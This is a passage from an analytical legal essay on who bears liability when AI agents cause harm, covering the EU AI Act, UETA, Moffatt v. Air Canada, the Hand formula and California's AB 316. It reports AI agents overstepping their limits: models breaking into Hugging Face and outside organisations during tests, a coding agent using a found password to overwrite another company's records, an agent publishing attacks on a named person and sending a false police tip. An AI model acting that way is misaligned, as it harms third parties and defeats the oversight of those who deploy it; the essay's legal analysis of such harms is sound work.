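
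Article 26 also leaves out a duty to inform the victim. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities, but not the person or company that suffered the harm. Other laws may require this, such as the data protection rules on telling people about leaks of their personal data, but Article 26 should require it too.

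### The dates, and what applies already

These high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment that moved machinery to its own law also delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. AI used as a safety component in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, and stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent have until 2 December 2027. Until then, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 binds the firm.

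Some lighter duties apply now. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened this duty, which had been to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Since August 2026, deployers that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. National authorities will supervise most deployers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems whose provider also made the underlying model, along with deployers in the same corporate group, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

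If the hobbyist behind MJ Rathbun, who had no customers, had lived in the EU, the exemption for personal use would probably have covered them. But the main exemption requires the activity to be "purely personal", and a public blog about named strangers may not qualify. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's highest court decided that publishing other people's personal data on an open website fell outside a similar exemption in data protection law. A court could treat an agent's blog the same way.

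Exempting hobbyists is sensible when their agents only do private tasks like sorting holiday photographs, but harder to defend when an agent can publish, spend money or contact strangers, because a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the person responsible was acting professionally. The exemption removes only duties under the AI Act, so Shambaugh could still sue for defamation.

### Do tests count?

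A laboratory that runs its own agent is both provider and deployer, so there is little doubt that it is the operator. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies to their tests.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The first requests to makers of the most advanced models included a question about whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

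The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet become formal investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

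The companies' best defence is an exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers the incidents and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent entered service by escaping from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't police the testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

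Scannell's reading fits the text better for a model that its maker has never released. The exemption ends when a model is placed on the market or put into service, and harm to somebody in the EU doesn't count as either. A company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service, but only if that use is "in the Union". The exemption, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as planned trials outside a laboratory, which is unlikely to include an escape.

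Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a narrower argument for applying the Act to unreleased models. It interprets the exemption as ending when a model is first deployed, even if only inside the company. A laboratory could then test a new model freely, but would lose the exemption once its staff used the model for everyday work. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that unreleased models may be covered, and points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Internal deployment is a sensible place to draw the line, but this reading helps the Commission only if the company had already deployed that model internally.

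The Commission has a stronger case when a laboratory tests a model that is already on sale, such as the one that sent the false police tip, because the exemption covers only activity before release. The exemption also gives no protection from other laws. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

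### Deals that nobody reviewed

American contract law dealt with unattended software long before current agents existed. Every US state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start or respond to transactions without review by an individual.

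Suppose a firm's purchasing agent, a piece of software, is supposed to order 1,000 sensors but orders 10,000, and the supplier's sales program accepts. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did, so the firm can't escape the contract merely because no employee was involved. UETA's official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool and says that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let such agents act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

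The firm is bound because it used the program to make deals. The control test and the supervision test don't affect this result, so the deals are no less binding if the firm watches the program less closely. This is fair to the supplier, who can't see whether anyone at the firm is watching.

Section 14, like the rest of UETA, applies only if both sides have agreed to do business electronically, although a court can infer this from their conduct. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake cancels the deal. If the firm had bought 1,000 sensors every month for years, the supplier might have had reason to know that 10,000 was an error, and the firm would have a better chance of getting out of the contract. UETA also lets an individual undo a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. That rule wouldn't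 help the firm, because its own program made the error.

A firm should therefore set a spending limit in the payment account, which can block an order that exceeds it, and not only in the agent's instructions. A supplier can't read those instructions, so a court may well hold the firm to an order that broke them.

A Canadian case concerned what an automated system tells a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, so Air Canada refused to pay.

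In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

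Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The decision doesn't establish that companies are always bound by what their AI systems say, though commentators sometimes cite it as proof of that. A company with evidence of careful testing might do better, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Still, the tribunal was surely right to reject the idea that a company can set up a system to answer its customers and then deny responsibility for the answers.

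### How careful is careful enough?

The company whose records the coding agent overwrote had no contract with the developer's firm. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and as a result caused the kind of loss the law compensates.

A well-known American test of reasonable care comes from a case about an unattended vessel. In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and could have raised the alarm in time to save it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

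B < P × L

Hand accepted that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. He held only that this barge should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, when tugs were constantly moving vessels around the crowded harbour. An owner who left a barge unattended on a quiet night might have been less careless.

Suppose that the overnight run, with no precautions, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each night of ruining another company's records, at a loss of $500,000. The expected harm is then $500 a night. These numbers and those in the table are invented. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the table compares the cost of each with the expected harm it would prevent if used alone.

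| Precaution | Cost per night | Share of the risk it removes | Expected harm prevented | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $1 | None | $0 | No |
| Sandbox that blocks outside systems | $20 | 95% | $475 | Yes |
| Hourly check by a person | $400 | 20% | $100 | No |

The spending cap is cheap but does nothing here, because overwriting a database involves no spending. It would matter for the purchasing agent. The hourly check does little because the agent takes about 50 actions between checks, so a person would usually find the damage after it had happened. With the sandbox in place, the remaining expected harm is $25, and the check would prevent only $5 of it. The check would be worth adding only if the loss reached $40 million.

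Making the agent wait for an answer might be nearly as good as the sandbox. If waiting removed 90% of the risk and delayed some work until morning, at an average cost of $40 a night, it would prevent $450 of expected harm. On these figures, the developer was entitled to go to bed, but the firm was careless to let the agent reach outside systems and continue without a reply.

Nobody knows the real probability of an accident, but at $20 a night the sandbox is worth having unless that probability is below about 1 in 24,000. Whether the hourly check is worth having depends more on the guesses. If it removed 90% of the risk, perhaps because the agent paused before each dangerous step, it would be worth $450 and the firm would have to pay for it.

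A more serious objection is that the formula gives the firm's savings the same weight as a stranger's loss. Some people think a firm should spend more than a dollar to spare others a dollar of harm, because only the firm benefits from the overnight work. Juries also usually decide what a reasonable person would have done rather than apply a formula. Hand's method is most useful for comparing precautions, which a firm could do before its first overnight run.

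Even if the firm was careless, the other company might not recover all its losses. Its own carelessness, such as having no backup, could reduce the award. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they have not settled whether lost data counts as property damage.

### "The AI did it" in California

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the maker of an agent, a company that adapts it and the person who runs it.

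AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The victim must still prove their case, and defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far somebody else was at fault. The developer's firm could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent to find a working password, but not that it owed nothing because the agent logged in on its own.

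Those arguments may be hard to tell apart, because a defendant who says that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable will often be describing the same autonomous choice in different words. AB 316 should still help victims, because it makes defendants explain what they knew and did. For example, the hobbyist could not have defended the attack on Shambaugh in a California court merely by saying that the agent wrote it alone.

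### Who should pay

Agents have no money of their own, so giving them legal responsibility would mostly protect the people behind them. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl reject legal personhood for AI agents and hold that humans are responsible for what the agents do. The next question is which humans are responsible.

One proposal is to treat whoever uses an agent like an employer, who has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. If a human engineer had found a password, used it to log into an unknown database and overwritten the records, the firm would have to pay. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, argued in 2024 that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This is the best argument for the proposal, because otherwise a firm could reduce its liability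 by replacing its staff with agents. The proposal would also spare the victim having to prove which setting was careless.

The comparison with employees is weaker where a firm has less control over an AI agent than over a person. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of managing human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale. A firm can't threaten a model with dismissal or retrain it after a mistake. Clients usually aren't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness because they don't control how the contractor works, and an agent trained by another company resembles a contractor in that respect. But the firm did control what the agent could access, so it is still fairly reasonable to hold a business liable as an employer would be. The same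 rule would be harsher on hobbyists, who may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay.

Another proposal, made by the law professor Gabriel Weil in 2024, would hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for harm from the distinctive dangers of advanced AI. A developer can see how its agent fails across thousands of customers and correct the fault for all of them, as Replit did when it separated test databases from live ones. It can also include the cost of accidents in its price.

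The objection to holding the coding agent's developer liable is that the developer didn't put the password in the repository or decide that the agent should continue without an answer. If developers had to pay for every such accident, their customers would have less reason to be careful, and the volunteers behind free software such as OpenClaw could face claims they could never pay.

The EU has moved partway towards developer liability. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the company with the ruined records would get nothing under it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that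 would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI.

A third approach divides liability according to who could have controlled each risk. For the overnight run, the firm would pay for damage caused by the open connections and by the decision to let the agent continue. The agent's developer would pay a larger share if continuing had been the default, and most of the damages if the agent had ignored an order to wait. The economic argument is that liability should give whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply a reason to do so. The Florida jury divided liability in a similar way between Tesla and the driver.

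This is the fairest of the three, but it could be the worst for victims. They would have to use the defendants' own logs to work out who controlled what, while each defendant blamed the other. Kolt's proposed infrastructure for making agents' activities more visible would help, because a court can't divide responsibility for actions without a record of them.

The best solution is probably to require the business that deploys an agent to compensate the victim first, then let it recover a share from the developer. British insurers will do much the same after crashes involving self-driving cars. The victim would need to identify only one company. The deployer would have a strong reason to keep logs and to check, before first running the agent, whether the developer's terms of service limit what it can recover.
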